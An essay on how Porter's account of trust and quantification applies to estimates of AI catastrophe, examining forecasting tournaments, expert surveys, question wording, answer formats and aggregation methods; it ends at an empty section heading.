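# Numbers, trust and distance in estimates of AI catastrophe

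## Why distrusted institutions turn to numbers

Debates about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on numbers, although no one can measure much of the subject. Researchers and company heads give percentages for the chance that AI will kill a large part of humanity. Theorists build mathematical models of developers racing one another, and labour economists score occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Officials, campaigners and companies cite the results when they argue about regulation, spending and the pace of development.

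In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group, asked participants in a tournament how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than 10% of all people within five years. The median answer was about 2% among superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 12% among AI experts. Both figures are subjective probabilities, or measures of how strongly someone believes something, whereas an insurer's figure for the chance that a man of forty dies within the year is based on a count of deaths. Researchers call the process of asking people for such probabilities elicitation. Sometimes they ask for a conditional forecast, the probability of a disaster given that something else happens, such as a new law or very fast AI progress. In conversation, people usually call the number p(doom), a person's stated probability that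 AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, though the disaster and the deadline vary by speaker. People who forecast elections or the weather can grade themselves with a scoring rule, a formula that compares the stated probability with what happened, but nobody can yet do that for forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100.

A race model is a mathematical game in which developers trade safety for speed. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, each team chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, but a careless winner may cause a disaster. In the model, the danger can grow when teams know how far along their rivals are. An exposure score is the share of an occupation's tasks that raters judge AI able to do or speed up. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated that language models, the kind of AI behind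 chatbots, could affect at least half the tasks of about a fifth of American workers. Lawmakers and companies can also turn a number into a threshold that triggers a duty or restriction when crossed.

The historian of science Theodore Porter gave an influential account of why institutions rely on numbers in *Trust in Numbers: The Pursuit of Objectivity in Science and Public Life* (1995, reissued in 2020). His cases are dams, public works, insurance companies and company accounts. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) applies his argument to the data science team of a large company, and *Models and numbers* (2021) applies it to the mathematical models that governments use in making policy. No published work seems to apply it explicitly to estimates of AI catastrophe. Each step of such an application needs testing, because Porter's engineers and accountants worked under conditions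 that AI forecasters may not share.

### How distrust turns into rules

Porter rejects the common view that other fields took up numbers by copying the success of physics. In interviews with Adam Florin for the magazine Triple Canopy, which began in 2017, he said that accountants, bookkeepers and economists developed their methods to solve their own problems, although they also wanted the dignity of science. In his account, a large part of the problem was that people did not trust them. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) uses "objective" to mean the opposite of "subjective", which covers whatever is personal, idiosyncratic or biased, rather than to mean "true". Distrusted people can offer objectivity in this sense because it leaves out whatever is personal to them.

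The process starts when outsiders challenge a group of experts. Until then, the group relies on expert discretion, which is trained judgement that others accept without seeing a rule. Porter told Florin that professionals left to themselves would use their expertise flexibly and make exceptions where these seemed necessary. Such discretion is hard to defend when challenged. *Testing bibliometric indicators by their prediction of scientists promotions* (2008), which applies Porter to the measurement of research, explains that a valid judgement and a personal bias look much the same to a non-expert.

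Groups with enough standing can decline to explain themselves, but weaker ones give up some of their discretion and adopt explicit rules, usually for calculating something. Porter calls the aim mechanical objectivity, which means following fixed rules so that any two competent people reach the same result, whatever their personal judgement. An official who turns down a dam because she thinks the site is poor must defend her opinion, but if she turns it down because the ratio of benefits to costs was 0.8, she can show the calculation. Porter describes this as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide", a phrase Passi and Jackson quote. In the next sentence of the book, he writes, "Objectivity lends authority to officials who have very little of their own."

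Porter uses the term "technologies of trust" for numbers and rules that stand in for personal trust in whoever decides. Societies have also used other substitutes. Passi and Jackson recall that English experimenters in the seventeenth century settled doubts about a result partly by relying on the word of gentlemen, a method that left the laboratory technicians invisible. Numbers, unlike a gentleman's word, also work among strangers. Porter therefore calls quantification a "technology of distance", a way to communicate with people who share neither one's place nor one's community. In *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People*, Livingstone retells an example from Porter's book, in which regions of eighteenth-century Europe kept their own bushel measures as a symbol of liberty. These local measures were no use for long-distance trade, and it took the power of the state to impose common ones.

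Taxes illustrate this logic clearly. A government could ask citizens to contribute their fair share and let them decide the amount, but Porter observes that they would dwell on their hardships and on what they had already done for society. It could instead let expert assessors decide what each person should pay. The assessors might do better than any rulebook, but their decisions would vary from place to place, and taxpayers would soon suspect them of abusing their power. So governments write tax codes. Accountants look for loopholes in them, the authorities respond with more regulations, and the accountants then look for loopholes in the new regulations.

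In the 1920s and 1930s, some leading American accountants argued that figures alone inform investors badly and often mislead them, that accountancy is an art of interpretation, and that the public would do better to rely on professional judgement. Walter Wilcox was still making this case in 1941, when he called cost "a very elusive concept" (quoted from Porter's book on the blog Surfing Complexity). Regulators wanted standard categories because they feared investors would otherwise lose confidence in company accounts. The accountants lost, and had to set up their own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, from dictating everything to them.

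Porter concludes from episodes of this sort that a profession is weak if it has to calculate by rule and may not say what its numbers exaggerate or conceal. Critics often describe government by calculation as technocracy, the rule of experts, and he grants that it takes real social power to make others accept one's numbers. But he suggests that the mark of an elite is its right to use discretion in public matters, and the accountants did not meet that standard. He adds that their rules still leave room for judgement. Accountants make many quiet judgements behind what looks like routine computation, other experts have to decide when somebody has broken a rule, and rule-following is always a matter of degree.

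### Actuaries, state engineers and the Army Corps

In Victorian Britain, by contrast, actuaries, the specialists who calculate insurance risks, kept their discretion. Some insurance companies had collected premiums and then failed, leaving customers with worthless claims, and parliamentary committees asked actuaries how the government might tell a sound company from an unsound one. Experienced actuaries from reputable firms answered that no fixed procedure could do it. In testimony that Surfing Complexity quotes from Porter's book, they insisted that soundness depends on judgement and discretion, and warned that uniform rules from the state might yield "uniform errors". One of them, Charles Ansell, feared that the post of government actuary would go to a gifted mathematician fresh from university with no experience of the business. *In Numbers We Trust*, Ravetz's (1997) review of the book,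 highlights their less attractive argument that too much openness would alarm the public needlessly, so the government should regulate through private, informal understandings.

These people calculated for a living. They accepted numbers and objected only to a public rule that would turn the numbers into a verdict without their involvement. An expert can express a personal judgement as a number and keep all her discretion, so a number alone is poor evidence of mechanical objectivity.

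The French state engineers of the Ponts et Chaussées, the corps responsible for bridges and roads, also calculated a great deal. Livingstone mentions that they used measurement to price public works and debated how to estimate the freight and passengers that a road would carry. They too withstood pressure to replace expert judgement with rules that anyone could apply, and they continued to make the decisions themselves, using their numbers to inform them. In a 1999 essay on Porter's book and its reviewers, Rob Hagendijk reports Porter's explanation that the engineers could do this because they were a professional elite, firmly integrated into a centralised state.

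The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and waterways, had no such protection. For a long time it hardly needed any, because the congressmen on the committees that oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts and did not check its sums closely. Then, in the Flood Control Act of 1936, Congress required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before the project could go ahead. Similar requirements for navigation and irrigation followed within a few years. Depression-era laws also greatly increased the scale of the works, and the additional spending drew stronger opposition.

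Electricity companies regarded power from public dams as creeping socialism, and railways held that canals were no business of the government. Both sent representatives to congressional hearings, which had traditionally been cosy, to question how the Army Corps of Engineers drew its samples, how it forecast freight on waterways and what interest rates it assumed. The electricity companies complained that the Corps exaggerated benefits by ignoring how demand varied over the day. The opponents rarely won, but they made it very difficult for the Corps to defend its own discretion. Porter argues that the agency spelled out its methods in detail mainly because it had to answer such challenges.

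The Corps faced worse trouble from inside the government. It built for navigation and flood control, while the Bureau of Reclamation built large irrigation dams in the arid West. On the Kings River in California, both wanted to build the same dam. A presidential directive written for the case assigned the project according to whether irrigation or flood control would yield the greater benefits, but the agencies calculated benefits differently and reached contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps and President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau. By 1940 the process was out of control, and the open political fight lasted more than a decade. To avoid another one, officials supervised by the Bureau of the Budget pushed for uniform methods across agencies and increasingly recruited academic economists to apply them.

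Porter, as quoted by Livingstone, writes that cost-benefit analysis became a universal standard through "bureaucratic conflict in a context of overwhelming public distrust", and that the megalomania of experts had little to do with it. Engineers developed the method before economists took it over. The ratio of benefits to costs never settled a decision by itself. Officials still argued over how to quantify benefits and what to count as a cost. According to Surfing Complexity's summary of Porter's book, the results remained negotiable and shifted with the politics.

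All of these groups faced demands for explicit rules, and the ones with secure positions could refuse, which supports an explanation based on relative standing. That explanation becomes circular if an elite is defined by its discretion, because a profession's loss of discretion cannot then be explained by its failure to be an elite. Porter avoids this problem where he has separate evidence of standing, such as the French engineers' place in the state or the list of enemies who turned up at the Corps's hearings. The Corps had patrons in Congress and usually prevailed, but it gave up some discretion because its rivals were strong enough to keep questioning it. Anyone who applies the argument to AI has to look for evidence of similar rivals, and cannot infer their existence from the production of a number.

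### Trust among insiders

Porter finds far less insistence on formal rules where experts know and trust one another. Knowledge that people pick up by working together, and cannot fully write down, works best within what he calls "tightly-knit groups". The last chapter of his book uses high-energy physicists as the example. As Ravetz describes it, the leading researchers judge one another's claims by a nuanced personal sense of who is reliable, and the usual means of ensuring objectivity, refereed publication and quantitative technique, are secondary. All of this depends on disciplined technical work by lower-status staff, so physics still needs formal rules.

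Formal rules of statistical inference were adopted first in fields that were less trusted. Drug regulators wanted objective tests because their field was so contested that nobody could easily tell discretion from arbitrariness. In psychology, the early adopters were parapsychology and educational testing. Parapsychology's claims were so suspect that it needed any sign of objectivity it could get, while educational testing gave school principals more authority over teachers. Porter compares weak disciplines to societies of strangers, where everybody is in some way an outsider and informal ways of settling disputes work badly. He interprets the insistence that a result means nothing until it passes a significance test as a gesture of public accountability, similar to filing a tax return. The American Psychological Association's publication manual once made the same comparison.

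The rules of statistics looked more unified than they were. Karl Pearson, who founded mathematical statistics as a discipline, was never keen on R. A. Fisher's small-sample methods, and Jerzy Neyman and Pearson's son Egon soon developed a rival to Fisher's approach. Psychologists, sociologists and economists wrote textbooks that blended these schools and called the result "statistics". Their students learned that there was one way to analyse data and that departing from it was sloppy or dishonest. So people who follow the same procedure can reach agreement even while its designers still dispute its foundations.

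Companies today mix personal trust with calculation. For *Trust in Data Science*, Samir Passi worked for six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company. The staff did not rely on performance metrics alone to decide whether they believed a model. Data scientists reproduced results to satisfy themselves, and specialists with different kinds of experience negotiated what would count as good enough. Passi and Jackson conclude that people build trust in such work together, and they stress that numbers do not come with rules for interpreting them. Colleagues who exchange a percentage over lunch can interpret it using what they know of one another's reasons and habits of exaggeration, which someone reading the same percentage in a newspaper does not know.

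### What rules protect and what they hide

Porter takes the case for rules seriously, though his history can read like a lament for lost judgement. When two experts must reach the same result, he told Florin, nobody can make selfish choices or get special treatment, and "the ideal of rule-bound rigor enforces a kind of equality". He asked Florin to imagine a welfare office where a few people decide who receives benefits according to their own sense of need. They may well respond to the suffering of people near to them, but the arrangement is especially bad for anyone they see as different, even without ill will or self-dealing.

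Discretion also makes it easy to hide failure. Ravetz traces Britain's closed, informal and paternalistic style of regulation to the Victorian settlement. He partly blames that style for the "mad cow" epidemic, when a complacent government did not even create a database of affected cattle and herds. This history makes the actuaries' wish to spare the public unnecessary alarm look less benign. Discretion could hide failures in AI too, since the people best placed to judge a system often work for the company that sells it.

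But relying on numbers has two drawbacks. The first is what Porter calls moral distance. In a passage of the book that Florin quotes, middle-class American philanthropists and social workers who worked on poverty in the early twentieth century relied on statistics to learn about unfamiliar groups, whose members they often had no wish to meet. The second is that a rule can hide the choices that went into it. Once the Corps had fixed an interest rate, for example, readers could not see that rate in the final ratio.

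People also adapt to the numbers that others use to judge them. Florin raised the case of IMPACT, a tool that Washington, DC adopted in 2007 to identify underperforming teachers and recommend their dismissal. Porter replied that there is always a gap between what officials measure and the indicator they act on, and that if the gap is wide enough, teachers can score well without seriously educating anyone. An indicator that gives useful feedback may work terribly once rewards depend on it. He told a similar story about General Electric, whose accountants moved money between categories to beat expectations year after year, until the company had to correct its reported earnings and pay a $50 million fine.

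Older critics of quantification went much further than Porter. The French social researcher Frédéric Le Play thought in 1885 that a hereditary aristocracy could govern almost by instinct and had little need of statistics, which gave newcomers to power a poor substitute for deep understanding. The philosopher Michael Oakeshott, writing in 1947, and Theodor Adorno on the left both suspected that calculation captures only the surface of things and erodes what it cannot capture. Porter reports these views with some sympathy but does not fully accept them. He writes that modern methods of quantification are neither evil nor false, though they affect morality and government as well as technique. He told Florin that rules can leave room for professional discretion. Surfing Complexity describes the book as sceptical that societies gain when they trade judgement for rigour. That description fits the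 accounting chapters, but the welfare example suggests that societies can gain from the trade.

### Objections to Porter's account

Ravetz admired Porter's *Trust in Numbers*, but in his review he worried about whether the numbers themselves are any good, a question Porter leaves largely open. He argues that when analysts do not reveal the uncertainty in their inputs, the output becomes meaningless, and people who believe it anyway have moved into pseudo-science. His example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, whose calculations he thought had no foundation in reality. The quality of an estimate does not depend on whether the agency publishing it is trusted or why the agency produced it. A Porter-style account of why AI forecasters state percentages would therefore not show whether those percentages are accurate.

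If Ravetz is right about environmental risk assessment, numbers can have authority even when they are openly subjective. He wrote that nobody in the field doubted any longer that values and assumptions influence the calculations, and that the field flourished and even gained strength from admitting it.

Historians have also criticised Porter's account, on different grounds. John Handel, in a 2018 essay for the blog of the Journal of the History of Ideas, places Porter among the scholars of the 1980s and 1990s who saw the authority of numbers as part of the rise of state power, and contrasts them with newer books. William Deringer's *Calculated Values* traces how complex calculation spread among partisans in England between 1688 and 1720 as an aggressive form of political argument. Mennicken and Espeland (2019), in *What's New with Numbers*, a survey of the sociology of quantification, write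 that on Deringer's account calculation spread in eighteenth-century Britain because it was useful for attacking opponents, rather than because of state control or generalised distrust. After the South Sea Bubble, the financial crash of 1720, each side in the quarrel over the national debt brought its own figures.

Other work shows people using numbers against those in charge, rather than weak officials using calculations to protect themselves. Dan Bouk found that American insurers of the late nineteenth century built new categories of risk and used them to discriminate against African Americans. African Americans then used the same categories against the companies and won in court, and the insurers responded by going out of their way not to insure them at all. Rebecca Emigh and her co-authors compared the censuses of Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States and concluded that social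 groups shaped the counting along with the state. Mennicken and Espeland add the example of activists who set "the 1%" against everyone else.

The criticism of tying numbers too closely to the state applies more to the wider literature than to Porter. Handel presents him as showing how experts used numbers to assert power over the public, but much of Porter's evidence concerns experts whom others forced to calculate, and he says outright that quantification is not all-powerful and has met resistance. His material also includes partisan calculation, since railways and electricity companies used arguments about costs and benefits to fight the Corps. Deringer's point still limits the theory, because people can bring numbers into politics to win an argument, without any institution trying to earn trust. If numbers arise this way, we should expect rival numbers to multiply, with no pressure towards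 a common method. Percentages for AI catastrophe could plausibly come from either an attempt to earn trust or an attempt to win an argument.

Porter concedes that psychologists and sociologists had good scientific reasons for using statistics, which let them study populations and draw conclusions about groups. Distrust explains why they insisted on a single, almost mechanical way of using them. There are good reasons to use numbers in government too. Mennicken and Espeland note that enthusiasm for numbers often comes from a desire to hold the powerful to account and to make inequality visible. *Models and numbers* cautions against turning scientists into shadow politicians, but would still keep numbers in politics. It argues that people should read them, and the models behind them, in light of the uncertain knowledge and disputed values they come from.

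### Putting unlike things on one scale

Rules of calculation require numbers, and much of the unseen work is in producing them. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines commensuration as "the comparison of different entities according to a common metric". For example, to calculate the Corps's ratio and judge whether a dam is worth building, an analyst expresses flood prevention, irrigation, electricity and construction in dollars, then divides the total benefits by the costs. Anyone can then compare a dam in California with a canal in Ohio without having seen either.

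Mennicken and Espeland separate three operations that go into such a figure. People first classify, deciding what counts as an instance of the thing. They then measure in standard units, and finally aggregate many measurements into a ratio, an index or a ranking. Each operation depends on the one before, and the classification is the hardest to see from the end result. Aggregated figures often circulate far from where people made them and look more precise than the underlying measurements were. Mennicken and Espeland cite Morten Jerven's work on African development statistics, which describes totals that are arbitrary, uncertain and full of errors, but that people still use to help decide where scarce resources go.

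Commensuration lets a government make the trade-offs it needs to choose between two dams. It also changes what people can discuss. Anything without a price is either left out of the cost-benefit ratio or included at a price someone invented. For that reason, Espeland and Stevens treat the claim that something is incommensurable, meaning that it does not belong on the scale at all, as having political stakes of its own.

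All three kinds of AI number depend on commensuration, which means measuring different things on a common scale. A probability of catastrophe puts AI on the same scale as pandemics and nuclear war, although each is supported by a different kind of evidence. A race model expresses winning, losing and disaster as payoffs in a single unit, so that a developer can trade them off against each other. An exposure score makes a nurse and a paralegal comparable by dividing both jobs into tasks and counting those exposed to AI.

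### Five questions for any number

Porter's cases and his critics' objections suggest what to ask when someone brings a number into a public argument.

1. Who distrusts whom? Porter's explanation needs a challenger whom one can name, like the railways at the congressional hearings. If a researcher volunteers a percentage that no outsider demanded, or produces one to embarrass an opponent, Deringer's account of numbers as weapons may fit better.

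2. Would two people following the procedure get the same result? This is the test of mechanical objectivity. Two clerks working from the same manual should arrive at the same benefit-cost ratio, though on the Kings River two agencies with different manuals did not. If one asks two equally competent people for their p(doom), they can answer 1% and 50% without either having made a mistake in the procedure.

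3. Where did the discretion go? Rules mostly move judgement to a less visible place. In the Corps it went into interest rates and forecasts of freight. In a survey of forecasters it may sit in the choice of whom to ask or in the wording of the event, and in an exposure score it may sit in a rater's idea of what counts as speeding up a task.

4. What does the number lose as it travels? The people who make an estimate usually know its definitions, its range and who dissented. A median already conceals the spread of answers behind it, and a headline can easily drop the deadline and the definition of the disaster as well.

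5. What does it justify? Under the 1936 act a ratio above 1 was a condition for building a dam. It did not show that the dam was the best use of the money, and the congressmen who wanted it had often made up their minds beforehand. A probability does not come with even that much instruction. Someone who believes in a 5% chance of catastrophe may cite it as a reason to halt AI development, or as a reason to get there before a less careful rival.

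## Asking people for the probability of catastrophe

A researcher who asks other people for a probability of catastrophe has to choose an event, a deadline, who will answer, the format of the answers, and how to combine them into one figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament and a 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, show how much each choice can matter. The institute now also questions a standing panel, which gave more recent answers in May and June 2026.

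### The event and the deadline

The tournament's organisers also asked about extinction, which they defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The AI experts' median was 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, but 3% for extinction from AI by the same date. The superforecasters' medians were about 2% and 0.38%. A journalist reporting how likely these experts think an AI disaster is could therefore truthfully give either 12% or 3%. The estimates were also lower for earlier deadlines. The superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe was 0.01% by 2030 and 0.73% by 2050, while the experts' was 0.35% by 2030 and 5% by 2050.

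In the AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about yet another event, human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". This includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question.

| Event in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
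|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of those ways together. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. The group's answers are inconsistent, although no individual contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version of the question. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year deadline should lower the probability or leave it unchanged, and it did not change the median.

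Wording also had large effects on answers to the survey's questions about timing. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach an even chance that machines outperform people at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others gave probabilities for fixed dates, and the curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to those answers reached an even chance after 34 years.

Other studies use "catastrophic" more loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. The experts judged each of 24 risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. Five stayed above 10% even on the assumption that people take pragmatic steps to reduce them. One of the five is inequality and unemployment, which suggests that "catastrophic"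 here covers much more than the death of a tenth of humanity.

### Who answers

For the tournament, the institute wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided which of them were experts and in what. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, called the participants a convenience sample of people who were willing to spend four months making forecasts. The most worried experts may have stayed away because they were busy trying to reduce the risks. But three superforecasters told him that they thought the experts were wrong, and that they would rather do crossword puzzles and read books than take part.

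The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports a total of 169 forecasters. Readers who commented on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted from the full report that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI as a grave danger. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suspected that the experts who joined such an odd project were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and therefore to arguments about extinction.

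AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, rather than choosing experts by hand. It offered most of them $50 or an equivalent donation. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered. Critics objected that researchers who worry about AI were more likely to reply.

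Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered them in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit on seeing the word "extinction". Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman machines gave the same median estimate, 5%, as the whole group. Some groups of researchers were less likely to take part. Women did so at about 66% of the average rate, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 69% for authors with more than 1,000 citations.

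Grace's evidence makes it hard to believe that a small group of activists produced the 5% median. It doesn't show what the 85% of researchers who did not reply think, and a fairly small difference between them and the respondents would matter. On a separate question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. If fewer than about 49% of those who did not reply would have said the same, the median for everyone contacted would be below 5%. It might still be 3% or 4%, which would be a striking opinion for a profession to hold about its own work.

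A different audience can give a very different answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a public event at Harvard answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, about ten times the researchers' 5%. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, ticked ranges instead of writing a number, and answered a slightly different question more than two years later. We can't tell from this comparison how much each difference contributed.

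### Rewards and persuasion

Forecasting tournaments normally encourage honest forecasts by scoring them. Months before this one began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such tournaments are badly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies for distant disasters are hard to find. Philip Tetlock is the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters.

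The institute dealt with the problem in two ways. For questions with answers due by 2024 or 2030, it set aside money for bonuses under a proper scoring rule, which gives people the best expected reward for stating what they really believe. A promise of $10 in 2100 motivates nobody, so for the long-range questions it asked participants to predict what superforecasters and experts would say, and rewarded accurate predictions.

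Karger and his colleagues tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-range questions. People paid to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people offered no reward. But the method depends on the target group knowing something about the question. Karger pointed out that someone guessing a random New Yorker's opinion on a hard question might sensibly answer 50%. It is unclear whether superforecasters or experts know anything about extinction by 2100 that would make them good targets. In any case, the 3% and 0.38% come from the question in which participants gave their own beliefs, with no reward for accuracy.

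The tournament had four stages. Participants first gave forecasts in private, and later compared and debated them in teams. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. Some exchanges were unproductive, with an expert citing the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord and a superforecaster replying that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. In other exchanges, a participant changed her forecast after a teammate pointed out a fact she had overlooked.

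Few people changed their minds about the main risks. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap narrowed, but the experts' median was still roughly eight times as high. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris not to put much weight on the change, because forecasts made in teams are not independent and the news at the time may also have reassured the experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in the peer-reviewed *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

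The format of the debate may be partly to blame. Former participants complained of slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the argument by the time they came. The institute later tried closer contact, but it did not help much. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* still reports estimates of existential catastrophe of 20% from a concerned group and 0.12% from a sceptical one.

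### Percentages and odds

The format of the answer can matter far more than the wording of the question. The institute also put the tournament's questions to 912 college graduates recruited online. When they answered in percentages, their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures were between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger at first thought that the institute hadn't needed to ask either group.

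It then asked people from the same sample again, using a different format. It showed them the probabilities of ten events, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each disaster. Their median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The earlier estimate for AI, 2% or 1 in 50, was 600,000 times higher.

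Neither answer is clearly their real opinion, because either format can cause anchoring, in which a number that people have in view pulls their estimates towards it. Most percentages in daily life lie between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks that extinction is very unlikely but possible will naturally write 1% or 2%, and hardly ever 0.0001%. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, introduced herself in an interview as an optimist about AI before giving a figure of about 15%.

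A list of freak accidents pushes estimates down instead. When the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant only that the risk was tiny. The experiment also changed the format and the examples at the same time, so it cannot show which had more effect. Testing that would require showing one group the rare events as percentages and giving another group odds with only everyday examples.

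Examples can also improve a guess. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely an American is to die of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, which is much closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Researchers can use events with known frequencies to learn which formats produce accurate answers, and the institute has begun to do so. Extinction has no such record, so anyone who applies the best format for bee stings to AI is assuming, without direct evidence, that it is the best format there too.

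AI researchers may be harder to sway. Grace and colleagues suggest that the researchers' training with numbers partly protects them. They also found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher answers, which makes a drop to 1 in 30 million seem unlikely. But in September 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the second format on superforecasters or experts. Even if odds and examples lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only 100, their 3% would become 0.03%, which few people would quote as a reason for alarm.

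### Combining the answers

Surveys of this kind usually report the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size. In the main version of the AI Impacts question, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Even the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points.

Suppose five people give probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is about 17%. Some forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds. They divide each probability by one minus itself, multiply the five results, take the fifth root and convert the answer back into a probability, which is about 4.4% here. Now suppose the most sceptical person answers in the other format and writes 1 in 30 million instead of 0.1%. The median stays at 5% and the mean hardly changes, but the geometric method now gives about 0.6%. If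 she writes zero, the geometric method gives zero, whatever the other four think.

None of these methods is simply correct. The mean suits someone who gives every respondent equal credence and wants to calculate an expected loss, but a few very worried people can dominate it. The median is little affected by extreme answers at either end, but it also doesn't reflect how extreme they are. In the example, it would be 5% even if the two most worried people were certain of doom. The geometric method gives tiny probabilities a lot of weight, which is sensible only if people can tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 10 million, and the 1-in-X experiment gives reason to doubt that they can.

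### What the panel expected in 2026

The tournament ended just before the release of ChatGPT, and the AI Impacts survey closed a year later, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest. A peer-reviewed account of the survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues appeared only in October 2025, when AI Impacts had yet to publish the results of its 2024 round. The institute's successor project, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), surveys computer scientists, economists, other specialists, superforecasters and members of the public every month.

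*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses the tournament's definition of catastrophe but reports conditional forecasts, which experts gave in the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. If AI progresses slowly and is only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid case and about 30% in the slow case.

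Splitting the question this way separates disagreement about how fast AI will advance from disagreement about how dangerous it would be. Anyone who wants a single number then has to weight the scenarios by how likely they are. If we ignore intermediate rates of progress, someone who thinks slow and rapid progress equally likely would combine 2% and 10% into 6%, while someone who gives rapid progress a one in ten chance would get 2.8%.

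The 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 given in an earlier report on the panel is not such a weight, because the institute had asked what share of panellists would choose the rapid scenario, out of three, as the best match for the world in 2030. An expert who is certain that 2030 will be ambiguous, and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance of a world that everyone would call rapid. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute then rewrote the passage to match the question. Another critic, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), objected to the scenarios' wording and complained that even the slow one assumed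 very ambitious progress. If the critic is right, the 2% does not apply to a world in which AI stalls.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about smaller disasters, specifically the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts about such an event, though in 2022 they had been far less worried about extinction. Their low figures for extinction therefore do not seem to come from a general belief that AI is harmless. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

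Defining catastrophe by a death toll excludes political disasters, such as AI helping to establish lasting dictatorships without killing anyone. The panel therefore also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040, according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. Two of them, China and Russia, are now. The median expert expected the count to stay about the same, but under rapid progress gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies would also become authoritarian. This question makes the loss of democracy countable, but the count depends on how the index's compilers rate each country.

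### How far the rules reach

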